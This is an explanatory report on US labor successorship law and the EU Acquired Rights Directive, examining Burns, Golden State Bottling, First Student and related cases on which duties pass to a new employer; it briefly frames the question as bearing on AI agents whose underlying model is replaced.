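# Which obligations to workers survive a change of employer: US labor successorship, the EU Acquired Rights Directive, and whether their tests could bind an updated AI agent

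## What happens to workers' rights when one employer replaces another

In the United States, labor successorship law determines which of an old employer's obligations to its workers a new employer must take on. The European Union calls this subject "transfers of undertakings", an undertaking being a business. Both bodies of law fill a gap in ordinary contract law, under which a promise generally binds only whoever made it. A similar question now arises when an AI agent makes a commitment and its operator then replaces the model it runs on.

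*NLRB v. Burns Security Services*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1972, concerned guards at a Lockheed aircraft plant at Ontario International Airport in California. Wackenhut, a contractor, had guarded the plant for five years. In February 1967 a majority of its guards there voted for a union, and in April the union and Wackenhut signed a three-year contract. But Wackenhut's one-year agreement with Lockheed expired on 30 June, and Lockheed gave the work to a rival firm, Burns. Twenty-seven of the Wackenhut guards were working at the plant for Burns on 1 July.

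Suppose the union contract promised one of those 27 a raise the following spring, and that Wackenhut had fired a colleague of hers in May for recruiting union members. She may want Burns to deal with her union, give her the raise, and reinstate her colleague with back pay. American courts treat these as separate claims with different answers, which also depend on how the old employer came to be replaced.

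### Four ways to replace an employer

In a share sale, the employer stays the same. A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, so it keeps its obligations whoever owns the shares. In October 1985 Echlin, a multinational maker of car parts, bought every share of a smaller firm called EPE and soon afterwards repudiated EPE's union contract at a plant in Fredericksburg, Virginia. Echlin had deliberately kept EPE in existence as a company so that it could set EPE's losses against its own taxes. In *EPE, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit refused to treat EPE as a continuing company for tax purposes but not for labor purposes. The workers were EPE employees both before and after the sale that day. The court left open that it might find a change of employer if a buyer kept only the company's name and ran an entirely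 new operation inside it. German courts start from the same principle. As Thüsing and Horler (2012) explain in *Transfer of Undertakings*, a change in a company's members does not change the legal person, and so does not change the employer.

In a merger, one company is absorbed into another, and under American state statutes the surviving company automatically takes on all the debts and contracts of the absorbed one. Rock and Wachter (1993), in *Labor Law Successorship*, justify the rule partly on the ground that it makes transferring a whole going concern cheaper, because its leases and licences move without each landlord and licensor having a chance to withhold consent.

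Often a buyer purchases a company's assets, such as its machines and premises, without buying the company itself. The general rule is then reversed, and the buyer does not owe the seller's debts. If the price is fair, creditors should be no worse off, because the seller now holds cash instead of machines. The U.S. Supreme Court listed exceptions in *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973). The buyer is liable if it expressly or impliedly assumed the debts, if it is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties made the sale to escape liability.

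The asset rule works badly for people who do not yet know that they are creditors. Rock and Wachter imagine a firm whose widgets explode after twenty years. The firm sells its assets, pays the creditors it knows about and dissolves, so people injured when the widgets later explode have nobody to sue. Some state courts have responded by holding the buyer liable if it keeps making the same product line under the same name. So even outside labor law, an obligation sometimes passes to the buyer along with the business.

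The Lockheed guards lost their employer, Wackenhut, in yet another way, when Lockheed gave the work to a competitor, Burns. Burns bought nothing from Wackenhut, and the two firms had no dealings with each other beyond bidding for the same job. Company law has no special rule for this event because the two companies made no transaction. Wackenhut keeps its assets and debts, and Burns takes on none of them.

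How far these forms should matter to workers is contested. In *Golden State* the U.S. Supreme Court declined to make labor regulators distinguish mergers from asset purchases, reasoning that the policies behind successorship apply as long as the "employing industry" continues. Rock and Wachter sorted the labor cases by form anyway and found that form predicted the outcome of all but a few, whatever reasons the courts gave. Their own chart suggests a simpler pattern, though, in which asset buyers and rival contractors are treated nearly alike. Companies that survive a merger or a share sale are treated very differently, keeping the old union contract without anyone having to agree to it.

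### Three kinds of obligation in American law

An American worker without a union has few rights to carry over to a new employer. Employment is "at will" by default, so either side may end it at any time, for any reason that no statute or contract forbids. Much of what a new employer might inherit from the old one therefore comes from union contracts. Around 1971, about 92 percent of these contracts limited the employer's right to fire, according to figures the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Burns*.

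The first obligation is the duty to bargain with the union, which arises from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 and the workers' own vote. The National Labor Relations Board (the Board), the federal agency that administers the Act, holds an election within a bargaining unit, which is the group of jobs the union is to represent. At Lockheed, the unit included full-time and regular part-time guards but not clerks or supervisors. If a majority chooses the union, the Board certifies it to represent everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. The employer must then meet the union and negotiate in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, but under Section 8(d) of the Act, neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession.

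A duty to bargain has practical force even without a duty to agree. In general, an employer may not change pay or conditions on its own until the talks reach a genuine deadlock. If it claims it cannot afford the union's demands, it must support that claim with evidence on request. Rock and Wachter report anecdotal evidence that skilled negotiators can delay deadlock for up to two years. For a union facing a new employer, the largest benefit is probably that it does not have to organize the workforce again, which is expensive and may fail.

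The terms of an existing contract are a different matter because they rest on consent. A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer that fixes pay and conditions for a period of years. A union that believes an employer has broken one can sue under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947. Such a suit usually goes to an arbitrator, since most disputes are about what the agreement means and the parties have typically promised to arbitrate them. Congress gave little guidance on whether a new owner inherits that promise, so federal judges have had to decide case by case.

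Employers can also be obliged to remedy past violations. An unfair labor practice is conduct that the Act forbids, such as firing a worker for union activity or refusing to bargain. The Board can order the employer to take back a fired worker and pay the wages lost in the meantime. This obligation requires an unremedied violation, but no vote or contract. By contrast, wages that the old employer simply failed to pay are ordinary debts, which workers normally collect from the seller after an asset sale.

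Finding that one firm has "succeeded" another cannot settle all three. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Howard Johnson Co. v. Hotel Employees* (1974) that no single definition of "successor" works in every legal context, and that a new employer may be a successor for some purposes and not for others. Burns, for example, had to bargain with the guards' union but was not bound by the union's contract. In this report, "predecessor" means the old employer, and "successor" means a new employer that the law treats as continuing the old one's business, whichever obligations it turns out to have.

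Claims about bargaining and past wrongs go to the Board, not directly to a court. A union files a charge, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, and the Board reviews the result. A federal court of appeals can then enforce the Board's order or refuse to. The court considers only whether substantial evidence supports the Board's findings and whether the Board stayed within the Act, so the Board has considerable discretion in deciding when a business counts as continuing.

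That makes the Board's membership important, and its members are political appointees. The Economic Policy Institute, in *After a year without a quorum*, counted 345 days on which the Board had too few members to decide cases after President Trump fired member Gwynne Wilcox. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The law firm Proskauer, in *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB*, expects the same reasoning to apply to the Board. Wiessner (2026) reported in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* that the Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August 2026, giving Republicans the votes to undo earlier Board decisions. The Board cannot overturn *Burns* or the other Supreme Court cases, but it can change how it applies them.

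### How European law reaches a workplace

Europe has no counterpart to the Board, and its law began from the individual worker's contract. Thüsing and Horler explain that, before legislators intervened, a seller who no longer had a business could dismiss its workers on operational grounds, and the buyer, having no contract with them, did not have to hire them. Under UK common law, the transfer itself ended the existing employment contracts. France legislated against this result in 1928, and Germany followed in 1972.

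The Community adopted a common rule in 1977, amended it in 1998 and reissued it as the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/23/EC* (2001), known as the Acquired Rights Directive (the Directive). A directive requires each member state to write its rules into national law by a deadline, which for the 1977 version was 16 February 1979. Germany did so in its civil code, France in its labor code and the United Kingdom, then a member, in regulations of 1981. States may give workers more than the Directive requires. German workers, for instance, can refuse the move and stay with the old employer, though it may have no work for them. National law also determines who counts as an employee.

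A worker who believes an employer has broken these rules sues in a national court, under the national statute. If the judges are unsure what the Directive means, they can refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and a court of last resort generally must. The Court of Justice interprets the Directive, and the national judges apply its answer to the facts and decide who wins. Most of the leading European cases are therefore answers to such questions, and some leave the outcome to the national court.

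EU law calls the employer who gives up the business the transferor and the one who takes it over the transferee. Where the Directive applies, each worker's employment contract passes automatically from the transferor to the transferee, even if the transferee does not consent.

### The same employer or the same business

These cases all raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the employer is the same legal person as before. After a share sale it is, and the inquiry can stop there. American courts also treat the employer as the same when the change exists only on paper, as when owners set up a new company to shed a union while ownership and management stay substantially the same. They call the new company a disguised continuance of the old employer, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Howard Johnson* that such a company remains subject to all of its predecessor's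 legal and contractual obligations.

Burns was a competitor of Wackenhut with its own owners and managers, and nobody argued that it was Wackenhut under another name. The dispute was over whether the business was the same. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, the Board's lawyer, Norton Come, described the test as "the continuity of the employing enterprise". The Directive applies to the transfer of an "economic entity which retains its identity", where an economic entity is an organised grouping of resources used to pursue an economic activity. Under either wording, judges accept that the employer has changed and look at who does the work, with what equipment, and for which customers.

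American law can hold a new employer to obligations it never agreed to, because owners negotiate the sale of a business without the workers and usually with other concerns in mind. In *Golden State*, the U.S. Supreme Court therefore repeated an earlier holding that the owners' freedom to rearrange a business must be balanced by some protection for its workers. The argument against binding the new employer is that a firm may take on a failing business only if it is free to drop the old terms and change how the business runs. Both arguments have weight, but neither settles how much of the old business must remain for obligations to carry over, or which ones should. American courts decide each obligation separately, while under the Directive the employment contracts transfer together if the entity keeps its identity.

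## Burns: a new guard contractor must bargain but is not bound by the old contract

When Burns bid for the guard work at Lockheed, it knew that the existing guards were unionized. At a conference on 15 May 1967, Lockheed told bidders about the guards' union, the United Plant Guard Workers, and its three-year contract with Wackenhut, which was then barely two weeks old. The Board had certified the union on 8 March, less than four months before the changeover. A Burns executive later admitted that the company had known all this. Burns won the work and staffed it with 42 guards, 27 from Wackenhut and 15 from its own other sites.

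Burns preferred a different union, the American Federation of Guards, with which it already had contracts elsewhere. In June it gave the 27 Wackenhut guards membership cards for that union. It told them that they had to join to work for Burns and would get no uniforms otherwise. It also said that it "could not live with" the Wackenhut contract. On 29 June Burns recognized the Federation as the guards' representative. On 12 July the Plant Guard Workers asked Burns to bargain with them and honor their contract, and Burns refused both requests.

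The Board found that Burns had broken the law by assisting a rival union, refusing to bargain and refusing to honor the contract. It held Burns to the contract "as if it were a signatory thereto" and ordered it to pay the guards whatever they had lost, with 6 percent interest. Burns did not contest the finding about the rival union on appeal. A federal appeals court enforced the order to bargain but not the order to honor the contract. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court on both points, by five votes to four on bargaining and unanimously on the contract.

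### Why Burns had to bargain

Justice White, writing for the Court, found that the Act required Burns to bargain with the union because it had majority support. The bargaining unit was unchanged, since the guards did the same jobs at the same plant, and 27 of Burns's 42 guards there (64 percent) had worked for Wackenhut. The election was also recent. When the employer stays the same, certification creates an almost conclusive presumption, usually for a year, that the union still has majority support. Lower courts had long held that a change of employer alone does not undo a certification if the new employer keeps most of the workforce. Burns therefore had no reasonable basis to doubt the union's majority, and it could not rely on cards it had unlawfully solicited for the Federation.

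On this reasoning the duty to bargain came from Burns's own hiring decisions. The Board had never required the winner of a service contract to hire the loser's workers, and if Burns had staffed the plant entirely with its own guards, it would have owed the old union nothing. It could not lawfully turn guards away because they belonged to a union, but it could turn them away for other reasons. At oral argument the Board's lawyer suggested that a "substantial number" of old employees might be enough even without a majority. The Court rested its decision on the majority, as the statute does. (When to count that majority, if hiring takes months, is a question the Court answered only in 1987.)

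Four justices would not have imposed even the duty to bargain. Justice Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justices Brennan and Powell, first argued that the union might not have had majority support among the 42 guards. Nobody had asked the 15 newcomers about the union, and nothing showed that all 27 former Wackenhut guards had wanted it. If six of those 27 had opposed the union and none of the newcomers supported it, it would have had 21 supporters, one short of a majority. The arithmetic is right, but the same doubt arises in any workplace with normal turnover, and the presumption of continuing support exists so that a union does not have to prove its majority again whenever the staff changes.

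Rehnquist's second objection, to the bargaining unit, is harder to answer. The Lockheed plant was a separate unit because Wackenhut and the union had agreed to make it one. Burns ran its Southern California sites together and moved guards between them, so a single plant was a less natural unit for Burns. The Board nevertheless kept the old unit because it considered Burns a successor, and the majority then relied on the unchanged unit in ordering Burns to bargain. The Court had declined to review the choice of unit, so it never addressed this circularity.

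Rehnquist mainly argued that a firm is a successor only if something continues on the employer's side as well as the workers'. Workers might look to the old employer's business to fulfill their contract, so a firm that acquired some of that business could fairly inherit obligations to them, much as creditors can sometimes pursue assets that have been sold. Burns had acquired nothing from Wackenhut, and had won the work over Wackenhut's "vigorous opposition". Only a group of employees had moved between the two firms. Rehnquist also worried about Lockheed, which might have changed contractors because it was unhappy with the labor terms it was paying for.

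That last worry applies more to inheriting the contract than to a duty to bargain. Since all nine justices released Burns from the contract, Lockheed could still get cheaper guards by changing contractors. But the justices disagreed over what a successor is, and Rehnquist's view lost by only one vote. It would rarely have covered guarding, cleaning, catering and the other trades in which firms win work from one another by bidding and buy nothing from the previous contractor.

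### Why the contract did not follow

The Board had argued that the reasons for making Burns bargain were also reasons for holding it to the contract. If the contract lapsed whenever a customer changed contractors, labor relations would become unstable. Workers would face a gap in protection and might lose gains from earlier negotiations through no act of their own. The Board conceded that an ordinary contract binds only those who consent to it. But in *Wiley*, a 1964 merger case about arbitration, the Court had said that a collective agreement "is not an ordinary contract" and had described it as closer to the common law of a particular workplace.

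The Court relied mainly on section 8(d), which leaves each side free to reject the other's proposals. Congress added the section in 1947 because it feared that the Board was judging what employers ought to concede. The Court had already applied it strictly in *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970), where an employer had refused in bad faith to deduct union dues from wages, in order to prevent any agreement. The Board ordered the employer to accept the deduction. The Court held that the Board could order the company to resume bargaining but could not write a term into its contract, even as a remedy for a proven violation. The Board could hardly impose a whole contract on an employer that had never negotiated it if it could not impose one clause on an employer that had bargained in bad faith.

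Wackenhut's contract, however, was no longer a proposal, because both parties had signed it, and section 8(d) also restricts a party's freedom to end or change a contract before it expires. If Wackenhut had kept the work, the section would have helped to hold it to the contract. Section 8(d) protects Burns only if Burns was not a party to the contract, and that was in dispute. The Board regarded the enterprise as continuing and Burns as having taken Wackenhut's place in it. The decision therefore depends on the Court's view that Burns was a different employer and had not consented to the contract.

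The opinion also gives practical reasons that apply well beyond guard contracts. The Court feared that old terms on staffing, location or methods of work would discourage buyers of failing businesses. It also saw a risk to unions, because a union that had accepted low pay to keep a small or failing employer in business would not want a large and profitable one to hold it to those terms. The Court thought strikes were more likely if the terms did not match the parties' actual economic strength, and it was willing to let "economic power realities" set them.

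Under the Board's position, Burns might also have had to treat Wackenhut's guards as its own employees from the first day, because most union contracts limit dismissals. It could then have replaced them only as the contract allowed, and would have lost the freedom to choose its staff, which the first half of the decision depends on. Burns might have inherited debts built up under earlier contracts. And because an existing contract can block a new union election for up to three years, it might have had to keep dealing with a union that it had good reason to think the workers no longer wanted.

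The Board had already declined to bind a new contractor to the old contract in a 1971 case about maintenance work at an Air Force base, where firms rebid every year. One difficulty it saw was that an employer that expects to lose its next bid has little reason to resist a union's demands if a competitor will have to pay for them.

Of these arguments, the one about failing businesses fits *Burns* least well. Guarding the aircraft plant was not a failing business, and Burns wanted to run the same service on its own terms. The argument about contractors who expect to lose their bids fits much better. Neither argument removes the gap in protection that the Board had pointed out. The Court accepted that gap to preserve free bargaining, and observed that many successors would find it in their interest to keep the old contract anyway. It also left the Board free to find, as a matter of fact, that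 a particular new employer had agreed to take on the old contract.

### The freedom to set the first terms

The Board's fallback argument was that even if a successor was not bound by the old contract, it could not change the old pay and conditions without first bargaining, as Board decisions had held. Burns had paid wages from 1 July that differed from Wackenhut's, so on this view it still owed the guards money.

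The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this as well. An employer can change only terms that it already has, and Burns had never employed these guards. Its duty to bargain arose when it finished choosing its force in late June, and no evidence showed that it had changed its own terms after that. A successor is therefore "ordinarily free to set initial terms" for the workers it hires. A guard whose old contract promised her a raise the following spring could not claim it from Burns, which could have started her on less than Wackenhut had paid. Her union could bargain for higher pay, but it would have to start from Burns's pay scale.

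But the Court added that when it is "perfectly clear that the new employer plans to retain all of the ...", the employer should consult the union before fixing terms. Such an employer, usually called a "perfectly clear" successor, must keep the existing pay and conditions until the talks end in agreement or deadlock. It is still not bound by the old contract, because after a deadlock it can impose its own terms even if the contract had years to run.

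The Court gave little explanation of why a plan to keep all the workers should matter, and two explanations have competed since. The first is that such a plan makes the union's majority certain, so there is no reason to delay bargaining until the hiring is done. On that reasoning, a plan to keep most of the workers should have the same effect. The second is that workers who hear they will all keep their jobs tend to assume they will also keep their pay, and stop looking for other work. On that reasoning, what the employer told them matters most.

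In *Spruce Up Corp.* (1974), the Board interpreted the sentence for the first time. A military base had moved the contract for its 19 barbershops to a new operator, Cicero Fowler. Before taking over, Fowler told the barbers' union that he hoped to hire every barber willing to work for him, but at different commission rates. The Board held that he was free to set those rates. Because he had announced new terms from the start, nobody could know how many barbers would accept, so it was not perfectly clear that he would keep them all. The Board confined the exception to employers that mislead workers, actively or by implication, into thinking they will all stay on unchanged terms, and employers that invite workers to accept jobs without first announcing clearly that they will set new terms.

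### What a new employer tells the workers

*Spruce Up* left unclear how early the announcement has to come. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) decided a case that depended on that question, *First Student, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, about school buses in Saginaw, Michigan. The school district employed about 55 drivers and other transport workers under a union contract. In February 2012, it chose First Student, a large bus company, to take over the service.

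On 2 March, while the two sides were still negotiating, a First Student manager met about 40 of the workers. He told them that the company would offer jobs to those who applied and met its hiring criteria, and that it typically hired 80 to 90 percent of an existing workforce. He said that sick pay and vacation pay would be "subject to negotiations". On 16 May another manager told a public meeting of the school board that the company intended to maintain the workers' wages, and the board approved the contract. The next day First Student handed out a memorandum inviting the workers to apply. It guaranteed fewer hours than the union contract and lowered the rate for work such as training and washing buses.

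An administrative law judge thought the memorandum came in time because it arrived with the invitation to apply. In 2018 the Board disagreed, with one member dissenting. It held that a new employer must announce that it intends to set new terms no later than when it first says it intends to keep the workers. First Student had said on 2 March that it intended to keep them, so it lost the right to set its own terms that day, more than ten weeks before the memorandum.

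The D.C. Circuit upheld the Board by two votes to one, mainly because workers who knew in March that their hours would fall could have looked for other jobs or urged the school board to reject the deal. The majority thought the burden on the company was slight, since it could have stayed away from the March meeting or told the workers there that it would set its own terms, without yet specifying them.

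Much therefore depends on wording. The following cases, all of which the court discussed, show roughly where the line falls.

| What the new employer told the workers | Case | Could it set its own terms? |
|---|---|---|
| It would try to hire from among them, but had not agreed to recognize the union or accept its contract | *Banknote* (1994) | Yes |
| It would not adopt the contract, and the health and pension plans would have to change | *Marriott* (1995) | Yes |
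| Jobs would be temporary, and it intended significant changes in operations | *S & F Market Street* (2009) | Yes |
| It intended to keep all of them, with no mention of new terms | *CME* (1976) | No |
| It would hire those who met its criteria, and some benefits would be "subject to negotiations" | *First Student* (2018) | No |

The last row is the most debatable. The Board reasoned that a promise to negotiate suggests that nothing will change until negotiations are over. Judge Silberman, dissenting in part, replied that every successor has to negotiate with the union, even one that has already set its own pay scale, so the phrase doesn't show whether terms will change. He also thought that anybody should have expected changes when the work moved from a public employer to a private one. He may be right about the phrase, but the Board's rule requires the employer to be clear, and an ambiguous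 phrase doesn't meet that requirement.

Silberman's larger objection was that the Supreme Court had written of a plan to retain "all" the employees, whereas First Student had planned to hire those who qualified. It had hired 41 of about 55 when the buses started running. Since 1975 the Board had held that it was sufficient for an employer to plan to keep enough workers to preserve the union's majority. Silberman called this a "regulatory agency's rebellion", but the court did not decide the point because First Student had given it up. Not all appeals courts accept the Board's rule on timing, either. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in 1977 that a stated intention to rehire is not enough by itself.

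### One sentence in a hiring announcement

Suppose a guard company wins the contract for a warehouse where 40 union guards earn $24 an hour under an agreement with two years left to run. It will take over on 1 July and wants to pay $21. On 1 May it posts a notice: "We look forward to keeping all of you on when we take over." On 1 June it hands out application forms that give the wage as $21. All 40 guards apply, and the company hires them all.

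Under the rule in *First Student*, the company became a perfectly clear successor on 1 May, so it announced the $21 wage on the forms a month too late. It has to pay $24 until it reaches an agreement or a deadlock with the union. If it pays $21 anyway, it underpays 40 guards by $3 an hour, or $4,800 per 40-hour week. After 30 weeks it owes $144,000, plus interest.

If the notice of 1 May had also said "We will set our own pay and conditions", the company could lawfully pay $21 from the first day. It would still have to recognize the union, because all its guards come from the old unit, and the union could demand the $3 back in negotiations. But the guards would earn $21 during the talks, so they, rather than the company, would lose money from any delay. The added sentence would not permit the lower wage if it read "Pay will be subject to negotiation", or if the company first used it on 1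 June. The company could also have paid $21 if it had posted no notice and just handed out the forms, since the workers would then have learned of the jobs and the lower wage together.

The rule therefore gives workers a warning, which a well-advised employer can supply at almost no cost. The warning protects workers against surprise, but it doesn't help a guard who reads the notice in May and has no other job to go to.

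### Employers that turn union workers away

Because the duty to bargain depends on whether the old workers make up a majority of the new workforce, an employer can try to escape it by hiring slightly fewer of them. The NLRB's *Ridgewood Health Care Center, Inc.* (2019) concerned a nursing home in Jasper, Alabama, where the old operator had 83 employees in the bargaining unit. Of these, 65 applied to the new operator. When the new operator opened on 1 October 2013, it had 101 people doing the unit's work, 49 from the old staff and 52 from outside. The Board found that the company had refused to hire four of the old employees so as to keep the union below a majority. If it had hired those four instead of four outsiders, the old staff would have numbered 53 of 101. The Board therefore treated the company as a successor and ordered it to bargain and to give the four their jobs with back pay.

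The members disagreed over whether the company should also lose its right to set initial terms. In *Love's Barbeque* (1979), an employer had hidden its hiring from the old workers so as to employ none of them. Nobody could tell how many it would have kept if it had obeyed the law, so the Board assumed it would have kept them all and denied it the right to set initial terms. *Galloway School Lines* (1996) extended this penalty to an employer that had discriminated against only some of the old workers. *Ridgewood* overruled *Galloway* by three votes to one. The majority held that an employer loses the right only if it would have kept "all or substantially all" of the old workforce, or if its discrimination makes this impossible to know. Ridgewood would have kept 53 of the 83 old workers, so it did not lose the right.

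In support, the majority pointed out that Burns too had broken the law to avoid the union, by recruiting for the Federation, and had still kept its right to set terms. But the Supreme Court never discussed whether the misconduct should cost Burns that right, so its silence is weak evidence. The majority's better argument was that the *Galloway* remedy could be disproportionate. Unlawfully refusing a single worker whose hiring would have made the old employees a majority could bring back the old pay scale for an entire workforce. But *Ridgewood* gives employers little to lose by trying. An employer that is caught owes jobs and back pay to the few people it rejected, and must bargain as it should have done from the start, but keeps its new terms for everybody else. Member McFerran dissented, arguing that this does not fully redress the discrimination.

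She also thought there was a simpler ground for holding the company to the old terms. The new owner had told workers over the summer that she expected to hire "99.9%" of them and to keep to the union contract. The Board majority declined to consider whether this made the company a perfectly clear successor, because the complaint had not raised the point in time. It also noted that the evidence did not show whether the owner made this promise before or after a letter of 15 July in which her lawyer told the union that the company would not accept the contract.

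*Ridgewood* and *First Student* are hard to reconcile. In *Ridgewood*, the Board returned to the "all or substantially all" standard, at least for employers that discriminate in hiring. Five months later, the D.C. Circuit let stand the Board's decision in *First Student*, where a plan to keep the union's majority was enough.

### The Board's position in 2025 and 2026

The Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 and did not resolve this that year. It resumed work in January 2026 with two Republicans and one Democrat, and it moved cautiously. JD Supra's *NLRB Refrain From Overturning Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) describes how the new members declined their first chance to overrule an earlier decision, in a case about remedies.

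In June 2026 the Board applied the older successorship cases to facts much like those of *Burns*. Parking Systems Plus, a New York company, had won a hospital's valet parking contract and refused to hire the previous contractor's unionized attendants. According to Bloomberg Law's *Parking Operator Illegally Rejected Union Workers, NLRB Rules* (2026), the Board held that the company was a successor even though it had won the work by bidding and had not bought the other firm's assets. The NLRB (2026) adds in its summary of that week's decisions that the company had told the attendants it would not hire them because they had a union, and that it broke the law again by imposing its own initial terms without bargaining. So an employer that refuses to hire the old workforce because it is unionized still loses the freedom *Burns* gave successors to set initial terms. Scott Mayer, one of the Republican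 members, said he was willing to reconsider a 2014 precedent on the back pay such employers owe.

None of the 2026 rulings appears to have changed the rule that an employer must announce new terms no later than when it first promises jobs. But the rule is less secure than it was. Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) notes that the Board by custom overturns a precedent only with three votes, and the Republicans now have three.

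The courts may act first. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Board in *First Student* partly because it owed "considerable deference" to the Board's reading of *Burns*. Proskauer's *DC Circuit Strikes Down NLRB Successor Bar in Major Post-Loper Bright Ruling* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the same court struck down a different successorship rule, which had protected a union from challenges to its majority for a time after a takeover. The court found that the Board had no statutory authority for the rule. It no longer deferred to the Board's judgment because the Supreme Court has since ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The July ruling does not overturn *First Student*, which involved the reading of a Supreme Court opinion rather than a statute. But an employer that planned to keep most of the old workers would probably now have a better chance of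 winning if it raised the objection about the word "all" that First Student gave up.

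## Golden State Bottling: a buyer who knows of a past wrong must help repair it

Burns itself broke the law by refusing to bargain, whereas All American Beverages had not mistreated anyone at the Pepsi-Cola bottling business it bought in Sacramento in January 1968. The Board still ordered All American to give a job and back pay to Kenneth Baker, whom the previous owner, Golden State Bottling, had fired more than four years before the sale.

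Golden State dismissed Baker, its leading driver-salesman, on 16 August 1963. In June 1964 the Board found that the company had dismissed him because of his union activities. The Board ordered Golden State and its "officers, agents, successors, and assigns" to reinstate him with back pay, and a federal appeals court enforced that order in December 1965. Golden State had still not complied when it sold the business.

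The sale changed very little at the plant. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Golden State Bottling Company, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1972), All American kept all but two or three of about 50 employees, the same 12 distributors and the same customers. It also kept Eugene Schilling, the manager who had fired Baker, and had made the purchase conditional on his agreeing to stay for a year as general manager. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the Board's order against both companies. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed in December 1973.

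Baker's back pay was more than he would have earned as a driver. In October 1964 Golden State began turning its best drivers into distributors, who bought its drinks and resold them. The Board found that Baker would have become one, and it based his losses on the profits of the most successful distributor. The Act doesn't protect distributors, who are independent contractors, but it protected Baker because he was an employee when Golden State fired him.

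### How the Board decided that the buyer knew

The order against All American depended on whether the company knew of the unremedied dismissal when it bought the business. No witness testified that it did. Schilling and Golden State's president, Edwin Crofoot, testified that they had not mentioned the case before the sale. All American had asked Crofoot directly whether any litigation was pending, and Golden State had warranted that there was none beyond what it had disclosed. Crofoot said he had forgotten Baker's case, although he had authorized substantial legal fees for it.

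The Board's trial examiner believed neither man, largely because of papers they had signed after the sale. In December 1968 Schilling, who by then worked for All American, offered Baker his old job on behalf of Golden State, although Golden State no longer had a bottling plant. In November 1969 Crofoot swore to an answer in the back pay case that did not mention the sale, which had taken place more than 21 months earlier. The examiner concluded that the two men had tried to hide the sale from the Board. He also drew an inference against All American because it had not called its own negotiators as witnesses.

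Disbelieving a denial does not prove the opposite, and at the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Golden State Bottling Company, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1973), one justice suggested that the evidence was only in balance, although the Board had the burden of proof. Norton Come, arguing for the Board, relied on Schilling's position. Schilling had attended a negotiating session with All American before the sale, where they discussed keeping him on. The Court accepted that the Board could infer from such contacts that he had told his future employer about the case. But it stressed that it overturns such findings only in rare cases, so the decision is weak authority for treating evidence this thin as proof of knowledge.

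All American's lawyer, Morton Jackson, objected that a buyer cannot protect itself against a claim it doesn't actually know about. That is a fair criticism of inferring knowledge too readily, but All American was protected. The warranty entitled it to recover its losses from Golden State, and Crofoot had promised at the Board hearing to cover any back pay All American had to provide.

### Four answers in 23 years

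The Board had changed its mind three times about buyers like All American, which pay a fair price and have no part in the seller's violation. In 1944 it decided they owed nothing. It took the opposite view in *The Alexander Milburn Company* (1948), which the Supreme Court dates to 1947. The buyer had kept all the seller's employees and knew about the charges. The Board presumed the violations would keep discouraging those employees from organizing until somebody remedied them, and it regarded the buyer as the "beneficiary" of the violations. Two federal appeals courts then refused to enforce orders of this kind, and in 1954 the Board returned to its 1944 view.

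The fourth answer came in *Perma Vinyl* (1967). Perma Vinyl, a Florida maker of plastic pipe, had fired four workers, and it sold its plant to United States Pipe in December 1964 while a Board case about the dismissals was pending. The new owner made the same product with substantially the same workforce and hired Perma Vinyl's president as plant manager. The Board ordered United States Pipe to offer the four workers their jobs. The Fifth Circuit upheld the order in *United States Pipe and Foundry Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1968) because the jobs still existed and only United States Pipe could give them back.

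United States Pipe had bought its plant while the 1954 rule still protected it, so it had no reason to pay less on account of the four workers. The Fifth Circuit called the change of rule "a risk entailed in the purchase". The Board had softened the change by asking only for reinstatement, not back pay. All American had a weaker complaint about the change, since it bought the bottling plant after the Board announced the new rule.

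### The power to bind an innocent buyer

Under section 10(c) of the Act, if the Board finds that a person named in a complaint has committed an unfair labor practice, it orders "such person" to stop and to take action that will "effectuate the policies of this Act". The Board emphasized the first phrase in its 1954 decision and the second in its 1967 decision. The U.S. Supreme Court preferred the 1967 reading. The Court had already said that Board orders could reach someone who took over a business to help its owner evade them. That person had not committed the original violation either, so the words "such person" could not protect an honest buyer.

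The argument works better for reinstatement than for back pay, because section 10(c) also lets the Board require back pay from the employer "responsible for the discrimination". The Fifth Circuit thought this clause seemed to put the cost on the seller, but left the point open. The Supreme Court omitted the clause when it quoted the section. DuRoss's *Increasing the Labor-Related Costs of Business Transfers and Acquisitions* (1989) criticized the Court for not dealing with the clause, although DuRoss had argued the case for the Board in the Ninth Circuit.

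The other obstacle was Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, an injunction, including one that enforces a Board order, binds only the parties, those who act for them, and those who knowingly act together with them. The Court held that All American was "in privity" with Golden State, meaning connected closely enough for an order against one to bind the other. It borrowed the idea from property law, under which a person who buys something that is the subject of a lawsuit is bound by the later judgment, even if they didn't know about the lawsuit. But the Court approved the labor rule only for buyers who knew of the seller's past wrong.

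DuRoss objected that Rule 65(d) mentions neither successors nor privity. He considered whether the unremedied violation might attach to the business like a lien, but did not think the rule allowed that either. The lien is still a good comparison for what the Court did, because the obligation stays with the business where the violation took place, and a buyer who knows of the violation takes the business subject to that obligation.

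The Board must give a buyer notice and a hearing before holding it liable. All American could dispute that it had continued the business and that it had known about Baker, but it could not relitigate whether Golden State had fired him unlawfully. Come told the U.S. Supreme Court that a buyer might also show that it had no room for the worker, who might then get only a place on a preferential hiring list.

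### Weighing the buyer against the worker

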